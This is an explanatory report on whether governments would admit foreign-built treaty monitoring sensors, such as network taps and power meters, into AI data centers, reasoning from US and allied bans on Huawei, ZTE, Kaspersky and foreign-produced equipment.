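# What bans on Huawei, ZTE, Kaspersky and foreign chips suggest about accepting treaty sensors in AI data centers

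## Treaty sensors and the reasons states exclude foreign equipment

Companies train and run the largest AI models in data centers that hold thousands of specialized chips. If governments agreed to limit the use of those chips, each would want evidence that the others were complying, and some of that evidence could come from monitoring devices inside the data centers. No such agreement exists yet, but researchers have sketched possible designs for the devices. These designs all pose a political difficulty because a state would have to accept, inside some of its most valuable buildings, equipment that a rival built or helped to design.

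Several of the states that matter most to a treaty on AI data centers have spent years excluding foreign technology. The United States, the United Kingdom and Australia have restricted Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecommunications equipment, and the Russian security-software company Kaspersky. China is replacing foreign hardware and software at home. Whether these exclusions are a sign that the same governments would refuse treaty sensors depends on what they feared and how closely the sensors resemble the products they banned.

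A treaty sensor is a device that records a data center's activity under an international agreement. The host is the state, or the operator under its jurisdiction, whose data center contains the sensor. The inspecting side is the state or international body that relies on the readings. Technical papers call the host the Prover and the inspecting side the Verifier.

### What would go into the data center

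A network tap copies or logs the data passing along a cable. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe taps that log a random sample of the traffic between servers, or even between single chips, so that trusted computers can check whether the traffic fits the work the host declared. Links between chips carry terabytes a second over proprietary hardware, which engineers would have to redesign or modify before they could tap it. Links between servers carry closer to 100 gigabytes a second and are more modular, but a tap there captures less. Even there, a full recording would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, which is why the taps would log only a sample.

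*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting the taps on the data center's links to the outside world instead. Each tap computes hashes of what goes in and out, which are short fingerprints that change if the data change and can't feasibly be used to reconstruct the data. The inspecting side receives only the hashes. The host keeps the data and must later produce whichever pieces the inspecting side picks, for checking in a closed facility. If the host has misreported a fraction p of its records, k random challenges expose it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, so 3,200 challenges catch a misreporting rate of 0.1 percent about 96 times in 100, however much traffic there was. Such a tap makes it hard to get the results of secret computation out of the building, though it does not directly prevent the computation.

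Analog sensors measure a chip's power draw, temperature and electromagnetic emissions from the outside. If P(t) is the power the chip draws and e(t) is the number of operations it performs per unit of energy, then it performs N = ∫ P(t) · e(t) dt operations in total, and the host's declared workloads should account for nearly all of them. But e(t) varies with the workload and the hardware in ways that are hard to model, so the estimate of N is uncertain enough that a small violation could go undetected.

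The same power meter can be harmless to the host or a means of spying, depending on how often it samples. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that readings of a chip's power taken 1,000 times a second can leak data even when the chip is running in a mode meant to keep its data secret. Aggregated readings do not pose the same danger.

Cameras and seals monitor the equipment without monitoring the computation. In the simplest scheme described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), inspectors visit, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure that none leave. Seals and sealed enclosures show whether anyone has opened a server or another sensor. None of this equipment is quite ready to buy. Cameras of the grade the International Atomic Energy Agency uses at nuclear sites are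 not commercially available, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) mentions reports that some seals from nuclear treaties have been compromised.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of the proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, five include tamper-proof cameras, and four include monitoring devices outside the chip. The comparison covers only technical feasibility and sets aside "sovereignty frictions", which the vendor bans illustrate.

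### Why the host cannot simply build the devices itself

A host that built every sensor domestically would have no foreign equipment to worry about. But the host is also the party with a reason to hide violations, and it could build a power meter that reads low or a network tap that skips some of the traffic. The inspecting side would then receive records that showed compliance during a violation.

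Buying from a private company does not solve this. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* takes as its worst case a host government that colludes with all its domestic companies. Cankaya doubts that states would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, "let alone their own governments". In the same worst case, the inspecting government also colludes with its companies and aims to steal the host's models, code and training data. Under these assumptions, each side would distrust any device the other had built alone.

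Human inspectors need far less foreign electronics. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but inspection is labor-intensive and cannot be continuous. Security features inside AI chips could monitor continuously, but Baker and colleagues find their track record mixed at best, and fixing a hardware flaw could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. Separate devices avoid this problem because technicians can add them to existing machines. But precise accounting might require one sensor per chip, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. One sensor per server rack would be enough if the inspecting side accepted larger errors.

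### Five grounds of exclusion

Much of the argument about foreign equipment concerns backdoors, which are hidden functions that let someone other than the owner read from, control or disable a device. But backdoors are only part of the case for refusing foreign equipment, which rests on five grounds.

| Ground | What the state fears | Example in a data center |
|---|---|---|
| Spying | The device sends secrets out | A tap hides fragments of a model in the timing of its hashes |
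| Sabotage | The device can disrupt the site or switch it off | A protective enclosure disables its chips on a false alarm |
| Legal compulsion | The maker must obey its own government | A ministry orders the manufacturer to sign an altered update |
| Limits of inspection | No test can rule out hidden functions, above all after a software update | A power meter passes every check, then starts sampling faster after an update |
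| Dependence | The state comes to rely on a foreign supplier, or its own industry suffers | A rival stops delivering spare sensors, and the host can no longer prove compliance |

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that taps and analog sensors could carry hidden functions for espionage or sabotage unless states took strong precautions. Some proposals openly include a destructive function. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a sealed enclosure around the AI chip, with an option to disable the chip permanently by blowing microscopic fuses if anyone tampers with the seal. Even a host that didn't suspect a backdoor could worry that this mechanism would go off at the wrong moment.

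Inspection has physical limits as well as limits of trust. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to image them without destroying the chip. A laboratory can strip a chip and photograph it layer by layer, but the host can then no longer use that chip, and no known method proves that the next one is identical. Laboratories can reliably image much older and simpler chips with a single layer. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the countermeasures from design through fabrication and found that no single one gives sufficient protection.

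Researchers disagree about how much inspection can achieve. Baker and colleagues think it is challenging but possible to scan the devices, tear down a random sample and oversee their manufacture. Cankaya classes every processing chip as "Always untrusted, even if inspected" unless the party relying on it made and assembled it domestically. He cites researchers who hid a function in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, which added no circuitry for a microscope to find.

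The disagreement stems partly from how many altered devices an attacker needs. Harack and colleagues observe that random checks work well against an attack that requires thousands of altered units, but poorly against one that requires a single unit in the right place. If a host tore down 1,000 sensors out of a million, it would have a 0.1 percent chance of finding the one altered sensor. Sampling is therefore much more useful to the inspecting side, which is looking for large-scale cheating, than to a host that cannot tolerate one leak.

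Updates make this problem worse. Firmware is the software stored in a device that runs its basic functions, and the device normally accepts any new version that carries the designer's cryptographic signature. An inspection therefore establishes only what the device was on that day. Altered firmware can change privileges or the route by which later updates arrive without changing outward behavior, and routine screening seldom tests for either change, according to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026). Baker and colleagues suggest a way to revoke the designer's signing key. A host could also forbid updates, but it would then have to live with any flaw discovered later.

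Every government uses chips that it cannot fully examine. Legal compulsion explains why a state tolerates this from one supplier and not from another. The inability to examine a chip becomes a reason to exclude it when its maker answers to a government that has a motive to exploit that weakness and the power to order the company to help. The company's good intentions are little protection in that case.

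States may worry about depending on foreign equipment even if it has no hidden functions. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that governments and firms in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe may turn away from American chips if Washington requires enforcement features in them. Chipmakers elsewhere would then gain sales without having a better product.

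### What a ban is evidence of

Governments often ban a company's products without a finding that they are unsafe. A government can treat the company as a high-risk vendor, meaning a supplier that it restricts because of who could direct it, even if no one has found a fault in its products. The lack of a published fault doesn't show that a product is safe, however, because inspection can rule out little and intelligence agencies are reluctant to show what they know.

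Stated reasons can also differ from motives. Trade rules give governments more room for security measures than for protecting local firms, so a government that wants to help a domestic manufacturer has some incentive to cite espionage. Security and protectionism may well both motivate the same decision, and outsiders will struggle to tell which was decisive.

The scope of a ban is usually better evidence of the reasons for it than its preamble. If officials bar one company but not others from the same country, they object to something about that company. A ban on every supplier from a country doesn't depend on the quality of any single device, so a treaty sensor from that country would start at a disadvantage even if nothing were wrong with it. A ban that covers parts with no software and no means of communicating is probably more about dependence on foreign suppliers, since such parts are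 poor tools for spying.

It also matters whether the government first tried a milder measure, such as inspecting the equipment or confining it to less sensitive parts of a network, and why it gave that up. A sensor whose functions nobody can alter might overcome the objection if the government stopped inspecting because the code kept changing. But if it stopped because it no longer trusted the supplier's government, better engineering will not help much.

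How easily the equipment can be replaced also matters. A telephone company that may not buy from Huawei can buy from Ericsson or Nokia, so a ban on Huawei shows what a government will refuse when other suppliers are available.

### Where the comparison could fail

Treaty equipment differs from purchased equipment in several ways that might make the bans a poor guide. One difference is that two parties to an AI agreement would each host the other's sensors, whereas a country that buys foreign routers gives the seller's government a possible foothold and gets none in return. Baker and colleagues propose that all parties use the same simple, open designs, and a state that slipped a flaw into a shared design would risk installing it at home. However, the two sides are equally exposed only if they have about as much to lose, and the state with the better models would lose more in a single leak.

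Sensors could also be few and simple, though "simple" seems the safer claim. Cankaya wants taps that nobody can reprogram, whereas a mobile network runs on code that the vendor keeps revising. Taps on a building's outside links might be few, but sensors on every chip would number in the millions.

Bought equipment often needs a connection to its vendor for maintenance, whereas Baker and colleagues would keep many treaty devices off the internet. This would protect against both spying and sabotage, because a device could not easily transmit to the inspecting side, and the inspecting side could not easily send a command to many devices at once. But keeping devices offline is in tension with a point from Harack and colleagues, that credible verification needs a fairly continuous flow of information and that every such flow opens another avenue of attack.

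The host would control access to the building, escort the inspectors, and could take sample devices apart. Yet in one respect it would have less control over a treaty sensor than over a router it had bought. It could open the router at any time, but the sensor would have seals to reassure the inspecting side that the host could not open it unobserved. A router company also risks losing customers if someone finds a backdoor, whereas the builder of a treaty sensor may be a declared rival, and the device would sit close to the secrets that rival most wants.

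The last difference is that a host that refuses the sensors cannot gain the inspecting side's confidence by buying from another supplier. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes harsh fallbacks: states that do not trust the monitoring could demand full visibility into each other's workloads or, as a last resort, switch the chips off and let rival inspectors confirm it. The first would expose more than most sensors do, and the second would forfeit the income from the chips. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful that closer physical access can often stand in for missing technology, in which case refusing a device need not end the agreement. How much this matters to the host depends on how much it wants the treaty. A government that believes it is winning the race, or that expects the other side to cheat anyway, may not mind losing the agreement.

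## The US exclusion of Huawei and ZTE and its spread to foreign-made equipment

The American case against Huawei and ZTE took shape publicly in October 2012, when the House Intelligence Committee reported on a nearly year-long investigation. The committee advised federal agencies and their contractors to keep both companies' equipment, including component parts, out of their systems, and urged private network operators to find other suppliers.

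The committee did not publish evidence of a backdoor. It said it lacked the expertise for a full technical review of the companies' products and had not attempted one. It mentioned unnamed American firms that had noticed odd behavior in Huawei or ZTE equipment, and it put further material in a classified annex. Its public argument was mostly about who controlled the companies. In the committee's reading, Chinese law obliged both companies to help the state when the state invoked security, and neither had documented its ties to the government and the Communist Party well enough to dispel the concern.

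Both companies had suggested that outside laboratories evaluate their equipment. The committee thought this would help less than one might expect, because nobody can find every flaw in a complex product, least of all one that a skilled insider has hidden, and the version running in a network may differ from the one in the laboratory. So doubts about inspection were part of the American position before any ban. The committee was considering whole telephone networks, though, and a network tap has much less to examine.

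According to Converge Digest, ZTE replied that the committee had focused "too narrowly on vendor locations not on equipment security" and had ignored the Western vendors whose Chinese manufacturing partners made most of the equipment in American networks. The objection was fair, and thirteen years later the US government began to act on it by restricting whole categories of foreign-made equipment, whatever the brand.

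### From federal purchases to imports

Congress turned part of the committee's advice into law in August 2018. Section 889 of the defense authorization act for 2019 covers Huawei, ZTE, the radio maker Hytera and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. Since August 13, 2019, Part A has barred agencies from "procuring or obtaining" systems in which these companies' products are a substantial or essential component, according to the government's page *Section 889 Policies*. Part B, which followed a year later, bars agencies from contracting with a company that uses such equipment itself, even in work unrelated to the government. Bidders must declare each year whether they use any, after what the Department of Defense page calls a reasonable inquiry. The law also restricts recipients of federal grants and loans, according to Security Magazine.

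Huawei sued, arguing chiefly that section 889 was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without a trial (LexBlog, 2019). A federal judge in Texas rejected the suit in February 2020.

A company without federal money could still buy whatever it liked. The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of March 2020 began to close that gap by requiring the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American communications, to publish the Covered List, a list of equipment and services that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. The FCC cannot add to the list on its own initiative. Additions must come from an interagency body with security expertise, the Commerce Department, a national security agency or section 889 itself.

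The rule, which FindLaw reproduces, also limits the list by function. Equipment can be listed only if it can route traffic, permit "visibility into any user data or packets" or let someone disrupt a network remotely, or if it otherwise poses an unacceptable risk. The last criterion is so broad that the limit excludes very little equipment.

The five companies from section 889 went onto the FCC's first list in March 2021, and Kaspersky joined them a year later. At first the list mainly affected subsidies, because carriers could not spend federal support on listed equipment, as CommLawCenter's *FCC Releases List of Communications Equipment and Services Raising National Security Risks* explained. In November 2022 the FCC, on instructions from Congress, also stopped authorizing equipment on the list. Most electronic devices need this authorization before anyone can import or sell them in the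 United States, so the decision closed the market to new Huawei and ZTE telecommunications models. The entries for Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera cover only certain uses, such as public safety and the surveillance of critical infrastructure, but the FCC stopped authorizing any of their telecommunications and video surveillance equipment until it had approved a company's plan for keeping the equipment out of those uses. A federal appeals court found in 2024 that the FCC had defined critical infrastructure too broadly, and the FCC adopted a new definition in July 2026.

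Models approved before the halt stayed on sale until this year. *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, reports that on June 26, 2026 the FCC barred further imports of these models from companies listed in 2024 or earlier. The ban has applied since July, but businesses may keep using what they already own. *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech* (Deng, 2026) reports Hikvision's objection that the decision was "not based on technical evidence or findings". But the law does not require a technical finding about each product, because it is enough that Congress named the company, as it did with Hikvision and Huawei.

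### Removing what was already installed

The 2020 act also created a program that reimburses small carriers for removing, replacing and disposing of listed equipment. FCC rules require carriers to do this work if they take the money or receive federal universal-service subsidies, but no order required every American company to remove its Huawei equipment.

The program ran short of money almost immediately. Congress had provided $1.9 billion, but the FCC approved costs of $4.98 billion, leaving a gap of $3.08 billion. For several years the agency could pay carriers only about 39.5 cents on each approved dollar. In 2024, then-chair Jessica Rosenworcel told Congress that about 40 percent of the participants could not finish without more money. That December, Congress let the FCC borrow the missing sum against the proceeds of a future spectrum auction. The auction raised $3.5 billion, according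 to iTnews' *US spectrum auction will fund purge of Huawei, ZTE*, which is enough to cover the gap. But the removal was still under way in mid-2026, six years after the act.

These were mostly small rural networks. A government that allowed foreign sensors in its largest data centers and later changed its mind might find them easier to remove, since the data centers would run without them. But removing them would mean giving up the treaty rather than switching suppliers.

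### From named firms to place of production

Until December 2025, every entry on the Covered List named a company. On December 22, the FCC added drones and critical drone components "produced in a foreign country", regardless of which company made them. It did the same for consumer routers on March 23, 2026, and for power inverters and advanced robots on July 28. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* that the new bans do not single out a country on their face but are widely understood to target production in China.

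A product generally counts as domestic, rather than "foreign-produced," only if it is manufactured in the United States and American components make up more than 65 percent of its component cost, a threshold that rises to 75 percent in 2029. A router designed in California but assembled in Taiwan is therefore foreign-produced.

The stated reasons combine sabotage, spying and dependence. According to a summary by Dori and a colleague at a Washington law practice, the security agencies said routers posed a cybersecurity risk and created a supply-chain vulnerability that could disrupt the economy and national defense. The agencies pointed to the Volt, Flax and Salt Typhoon campaigns, in which hackers exploited weaknesses in consumer routers. These attacks show that routers are a useful target, but attackers can exploit flaws in a router wherever it was made. The breadth of the ban makes more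 sense as an attempt to move manufacturing to the United States, with security as one of the motives.

The entry for inverters is more selective. Inverters turn the direct current from solar panels and batteries into the alternating current of the grid, so someone who controlled many of them remotely could disturb the power supply. After complaints that earlier entries were too broad, the Department of War narrowed this one within weeks. The FCC's notice of August 2026 limits it to inverters that work in parallel with the public grid and that contain, or can accept, a component for remote communication, wired or wireless. Inverters that cannot connect to the grid are no longer covered, because any damage would stay local.

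This is the most encouraging precedent in the American rules for a treaty sensor that stays offline. The department distinguished between devices by what a foreign power could do with them, and a device with no means of remote communication fell outside the ban. In the same notice, the department also exempted inverters that qualify for a domestic manufacturing tax credit, saying that Congress and the president had chosen to treat them as American. The credit excludes products made with material help from certain foreign entities, so it has some bearing on security, but it is an odd test of whether a device is dangerous.

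New listings usually don't affect earlier approvals, so households can keep their routers and shops can keep importing models that were already authorized. This protection is not permanent. In July, the FCC proposed to stop imports of "military-grade" foreign drones that it had previously approved, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

Under a rule from October 2025, a change to an approved device, even a security patch, could turn it into prohibited equipment. Applied to the new categories, the rule would have left millions of routers with known flaws. The FCC waived it for software and firmware updates that protect consumers, and the waivers now run until 2029. Parts shortages then forced the agency to allow some hardware changes as well. Treaty sensors would raise the same conflict between restricting changes to approved devices and fixing their security flaws.

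### Components and test laboratories

Relabeling a Huawei device does not get it past the Covered List, because the FCC decides who produced it by looking at "the totality of the circumstances". Until autumn 2026, however, another company's device could contain a Huawei chip and still be authorized. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), adopted on July 22, barred new authorizations for devices that contain "logic-bearing" hardware from a listed company, if the device would have been barred had that company made all of it. The rule took effect on October 13, 2026, according to Pillsbury (2026). Applications pending by then can go ahead under the old rules.

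A component is logic-bearing if it uses digital techniques and generates and uses timing signals at more than 9,000 pulses a second, or if it uses radio-frequency energy to process data. This definition is broad enough to cover practically every modern chip, as well as optical transceivers, the parts that turn electrical signals into light. It excludes housings, screws, simple resistors, cables and plain batteries, though it probably includes a battery with a management chip.

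The FCC's reasoning comes closer than any other American text to the worries about treaty sensors. The agency noted that a chip can accept new firmware, respond to remote signals or activate dormant code years later. Antivirus software and firewalls are generally not designed to find malicious logic in silicon, and the buyer of a finished device cannot audit it. The agency also cited a comment by two scholars at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, who thought the risks were particularly pronounced in data centers.

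Trade associations wanted the rule limited to parts that can route or see user data. The FCC refused, arguing that a compromised encryption chip might do neither and still contain a dormant function, and that faulty logic could cause power surges that interrupt communications. Being offline therefore helps a sensor less under the component rule than under the inverter entry, because removing a device's network connection does not remove the listed chip.

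On the other side, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies wanted to ban every component from listed firms, and the Hudson scholars wanted to ban chips from any company under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction. The FCC rejected both proposals for now, the second because it had little evidence for it and the industry had described enormous practical difficulties. It also left out software, but has asked for comment on including it. The exemption for parts without logic, such as screws, suggests that security was the main motive here, since a government that chiefly wanted to help domestic manufacturers would have had little reason to exempt them.

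Most recently, on October 29, 2026, the FCC voted to stop recognizing equipment-testing laboratories and certification bodies in countries, including China, that do not give American laboratories reciprocal treatment. The prohibition is due to take effect in December 2028. According to ChinaTechNews' *FCC bans Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026), 82 percent of electronics for the American market were tested in Chinese laboratories in 2025, and about 4 percent in laboratories in the United States. An earlier rule covered only laboratories owned or controlled by a foreign adversary. Under that rule, the FCC had withdrawn or denied recognition for 23 laboratories by the end of April.

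FCC chair Brendan Carr said that Chinese testing laboratories see confidential product details months before release and could let insecure equipment through or steal designs. Chinese experts quoted by Chi (2026), in *US FCC vote to bar Chinese testing labs amounts to non-market tactic*, called the decision to bar them a non-market tactic that would raise costs. An FCC order of April 2026 also favors American laboratories because they "can legally be compelled" to answer the agency's questions. Washington trusts its own laboratories partly for the same reason it fears Chinese companies, which is that their home government can compel them. Any country would reason this way, so neither side of an AI treaty could leave sensor testing to the other.

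| Rule | What it restricts | Status in December 2026 | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 889 | Federal purchases, contractors and grants involving five named Chinese firms and others that the Pentagon adds | In force since 2019 and 2020 | Equipment that cannot route or see user data; waiver by the Director of National Intelligence |
| Halt to authorizations | New models from named firms | In force since 2022 | Approved plan for permitted uses of Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera products |
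| Older models | Import and marketing of approved models from firms listed by 2024 | In force since July 2026 | Equipment already in use |
| Drones | New foreign-made models and critical components | In force since December 2025 | Conditional Approval; toys; domestic products and a Pentagon-cleared list until 2028 |
| Consumer routers | New foreign-made models | In force since March 2026 | Conditional Approval |
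| Inverters and mobile robots | New foreign-made models with network connections | In force since July 2026; inverter entry narrowed in August | Conditional Approval |
| Components | New devices containing listed firms' digital hardware | In force since October 13, 2026 | Applications already pending |
| Test laboratories | Testing in China and other countries without reciprocity | Adopted October 2026, due to take effect in December 2028 | Countries that give US laboratories reciprocal treatment |

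### Waivers and Conditional Approvals

Section 889 originally let the head of an agency grant a company one waiver, if the company gave a compelling reason, disclosed all the listed equipment in its supply chain and submitted a plan to phase it out. Those waivers could last no more than two years after each part took effect, so the last of them expired in August 2022. Now only the Director of National Intelligence can grant a waiver, in the interest of national security. Congress meant the agencies' waivers to give companies time to remove equipment, whereas a treaty sensor would need permission to stay, which only the Director's waiver could plausibly give.

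The newer bans on categories of foreign-made equipment allow an exemption called Conditional Approval. A manufacturer applies to the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security (for robots, only to the Department of War), and if the department finds that the product poses no unacceptable risk, the FCC exempts it. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the manufacturer must disclose its owners and directors with their nationalities, every component with its country of origin, the party responsible for software updates, and any supplier whose loss would stop production. It must also present a plan, with dates and committed investment, for establishing or expanding manufacturing in the United States.

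Netgear, Adtran and Amazon's Eero have obtained approvals for routers. Most successful applicants are headquartered or incorporated in the United States or allied countries, so there is little sign yet that a Chinese firm could win approval by disclosing everything. The manufacturing plan would also defeat the purpose of a treaty sensor, because the Chinese side would have reason to distrust an American factory under American control.

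### Importing a network tap

Suppose the United States and China agree to put network taps on the external links of their largest data centers. If the first Chinese-built tap reached an American port in 2027, it might get no further, depending on who made it.

The FCC could not authorize the tap if Huawei made it. A network tap would very probably count as telecommunications equipment, and listed equipment cannot use the exemptions from authorization that some other devices get. Conditional Approval would not help, because it applies to the categories listed by place of production, not to Huawei's own entry.

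Section 889 would be a second obstacle if the data center's operator sells services to the federal government, as the leading AI and cloud companies do. The law exempts equipment that can neither route user traffic nor make it visible, but a tap has to read the traffic, even if it gives the inspecting side only hashes. The operator might argue that it houses the tap but does not "use" it, but it would be risking its federal contracts on an argument that no court has considered.

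If the maker were instead a Chinese company, or even a state laboratory, that is not on the list and has no tie to a listed firm, no current entry would exclude the tap. The tap is not a drone, an inverter or a robot, and the router entry covers consumer-grade devices meant mainly for homes. If the tap contained no listed firm's chips, an importer could seek ordinary authorization, with the tests done outside China once the laboratory rule takes effect. That rule would not prevent Chinese specialists from also examining the tap for the treaty's purposes.

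Despite this gap, the executive branch could still block such a tap. The Pentagon can extend section 889 to companies that it reasonably believes the Chinese government owns or controls, and the Commerce Department can review and block purchases of technology from foreign adversaries under a separate executive order. A security agency could also ask for a new entry on the Covered List, which can happen very fast. The FCC listed inverters and robots one day after it received the July determinations on them. Because of the gap, a president who wanted to admit such a tap would not need a new law to get it past the Covered List. But the executive branch would have to refrain from using its powers, and a later president might decide to use them.

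A jointly designed tap could be illegal to import even if both governments were satisfied with it. American and Chinese engineers might design the tap together, a factory in a third country might assemble it, and both governments might take samples apart and find nothing wrong. But suppose one of its chips came from a Huawei subsidiary, which the FCC treats as listed because its parent is. The tap could not get authorization, because the chip runs far above 9,000 pulses a second and a tap made entirely by Huawei could not get authorization either. The rule sets no minimum share of parts from listed firms and makes no exception for devices that pass inspection.

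The tap would pass if Huawei had made its casing or a connector instead of its chip. It would also pass, for now, if Huawei had written the firmware for another company's chip, even though firmware is easier than a chip to alter after inspection. The practical remedy is to replace the chip with one from an unlisted maker. The designers would need to know the origin of every digital part, and they could have to redesign and vet the tap again each time another maker is listed.

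If no substitute existed, it seems the FCC could waive its component rule for the jointly designed tap without Congress. The rule is the FCC's own and rests partly on its general powers over radio equipment, and the agency has repeatedly waived its own rules this year. A waiver for the tap built by Huawei would be harder, because Congress put Huawei on the list through section 889 and ordered the FCC to stop authorizing listed equipment.

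The federal government could try to avoid the FCC by taking ownership of the taps, because the agency's powers over radio equipment do not extend to devices for the government's own use. But Part A of section 889 would then apply to the Huawei tap, since the government would be "obtaining" it, and officials would need a waiver from the Director of National Intelligence. This arrangement might work for a pilot with a few devices. A lasting program would be safer with an act of Congress that exempts treaty equipment by name and specifies who must vet it. A treaty approved by the Senate could have the same effect if its terms applied directly as domestic law, but an agreement the president made alone could not override section 889.

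## The bans on Kaspersky security software

Antivirus software is more like a monitoring device than most of the equipment on the Covered List, because it monitors activity on somebody else's computer and sends information to its maker. Moscow-based Kaspersky had more than 400 million users around the time the United States removed its products from federal computers in 2017. Germany, Britain and Australia later acted against the same software, though their measures varied in severity. The American government explained in unusual detail why it found the company's safeguards inadequate.

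### What antivirus software can do

Antivirus software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, because malware could hide from a program with fewer privileges. From there it can open any file and stop any other program. It compares files with signatures, which are descriptions of known malware that the maker constantly updates, and it uploads suspicious files for analysis. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) points out in *Virenschutzsoftware des Herstellers Kaspersky* (2022) that these updates and uploads require a permanent, encrypted link to the maker's servers, and that the user cannot check this link.

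Someone who controlled the software could abuse each of these functions without adding a new one. In *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia summarizes how the department thought this might happen. The software could copy a file of interest on the pretext of checking it for malware, install malicious code as a security update, or ignore a malicious file.

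Theft through security software can be hard to distinguish from the software's normal operation. *BIS Issues First ICTS Ban Prohibiting Sales and Updates to Kaspersky Products*, a note by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes 2017 press reports that Russian hackers had obtained secret files from a National Security Agency contractor's computer through its Kaspersky software. Kaspersky said that its software had found the agency's hacking tools on the computer, correctly identified them as malware and uploaded them, and that the company then deleted the files. Even by this account, secret American files reached a Russian company because its product worked as designed.

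A network tap has the same basic function as Kaspersky's software because it reads the host's traffic for an outsider, but it does not need to control the host's computers. A power meter is much less comparable because it cannot open files.

### The federal ban of 2017

In May 2017, the heads of six American intelligence agencies told a Senate committee that they would not be comfortable with Kaspersky products on their own computers. That July, the company's founder, Eugene Kaspersky, proposed to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) a "deeper, collaborative examination" of the company and its products, according to a letter that Kaspersky later published. DHS replied in August that it would be in touch. The company heard nothing more until September 13, when it learned that DHS had ordered federal agencies to remove its software.

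The order, CISA's *BOD 17-01*, gave agencies 30 days to find the products, 60 days to plan the removal and 90 days to begin removing them. DHS accepted a written response from the company and met its representatives in November, but confirmed the order without changes in December. Fourteen agencies had found Kaspersky products on their systems.

In *Implementation of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) Binding Operational Directive* (2017), Jeanette Manfra, the DHS official responsible for cybersecurity, gave Congress three reasons for the Kaspersky ban: the ties between Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence, Russian laws that let the intelligence services demand the company's help, and the broad access that all antivirus software has. She called the choice of an antivirus product a decision "ultimately based in trust".

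DHS made a more detailed legal argument than the House committee had made about Huawei. It said Russian laws allowed the Federal Security Service (FSB) to compel companies to assist it, place its officers in them with their consent, and require them to install surveillance equipment. The FSB could also intercept communications on Russian networks, so Kaspersky might expose its customers' data without knowing it. And because Kaspersky needed FSB licenses to do business, the FSB could pressure it without invoking any of these laws.

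The 2017 order is hard to explain as protectionism, because federal agencies' active licenses were worth less than $54,000, about 0.03 percent of Kaspersky's annual U.S. sales.

Congress went further that December. Section 1634 of the defense authorization act for 2018 prohibited every part of the federal government from using any hardware, software or service that Kaspersky had developed or provided, even in part. The ban took effect in October 2018 and covered national security systems, training, threat intelligence reports, and Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, all of which the DHS order had left out.

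### How much proof the courts required

Kaspersky objected that the government had punished it without evidence of wrongdoing. Its legal complaint cited Manfra's testimony that the government had no conclusive evidence that the company had helped anyone breach a federal system. DHS did not really contest this. Acting secretary Elaine Duke wrote that the risks "exist regardless of whether" anyone had already used the products for malicious purposes. She had also seen classified information that she regarded as further support for the decision, but she thought the unclassified record was enough to justify it.

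No court reviewed the evidence behind the DHS order. The district court dismissed Kaspersky's challenge to the order in May 2018 because section 1634 would have kept the company's software off federal computers even if it had won. Kaspersky's remaining claim was that section 1634 was a bill of attainder, an argument Huawei later made against section 889.

The appeals court rejected the claim in November 2018. In *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, Judge David Tatel (2018) wrote for the court that the burden on the company was not so far out of proportion to the law's protective purpose that Congress must have meant to punish it. He reasoned that, given how much harm an intrusion could do, a "not insignificant probability" that the products could have compromised federal systems was enough, and Congress did not have to wait for provable damage.

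In effect, the court required much less evidence that Kaspersky threatened government computers than that section 1634 was meant to protect them. Tatel found that the law would pass even the stricter test in earlier cases, under which a law's protective aims must be clear and convincing. He also stressed that private customers could still buy the software, so the ruling did not endorse a ban on all sales.

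The reasoning resembles a comparison of expected costs. Removing a product makes sense if p × H > C, where p is the probability that someone turns it against its user, H is the harm if that happens, and C is the cost of doing without it. If replacing the software cost $1 million and a serious breach would cost $1 billion, the break-even probability would be one in a thousand. The court did no such arithmetic, but other antivirus products were on the market, so C was small and p did not need to be large to justify removal.

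### The safeguards that Kaspersky offered

Kaspersky (2017) denied having "inappropriate ties with any government", and that October the company announced a program to make its products easier to check. It opened its first transparency center in Zurich in 2018 and later added others around the world. Governments and business customers can review Kaspersky's source code, software updates and malware detection rules at these centers. The idea was similar to that of Huawei's laboratory in Britain. Kaspersky also moved the processing of many customers' data to Switzerland.

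These measures have obvious gaps. A reviewer in Zurich sees the code that exists on the day of the visit, and still has to establish that customers run the same code. The detection rules can change daily, and a malicious rule might simply search for documents containing certain words. Even if the data is stored in Switzerland, someone in Moscow may be able to access it remotely.

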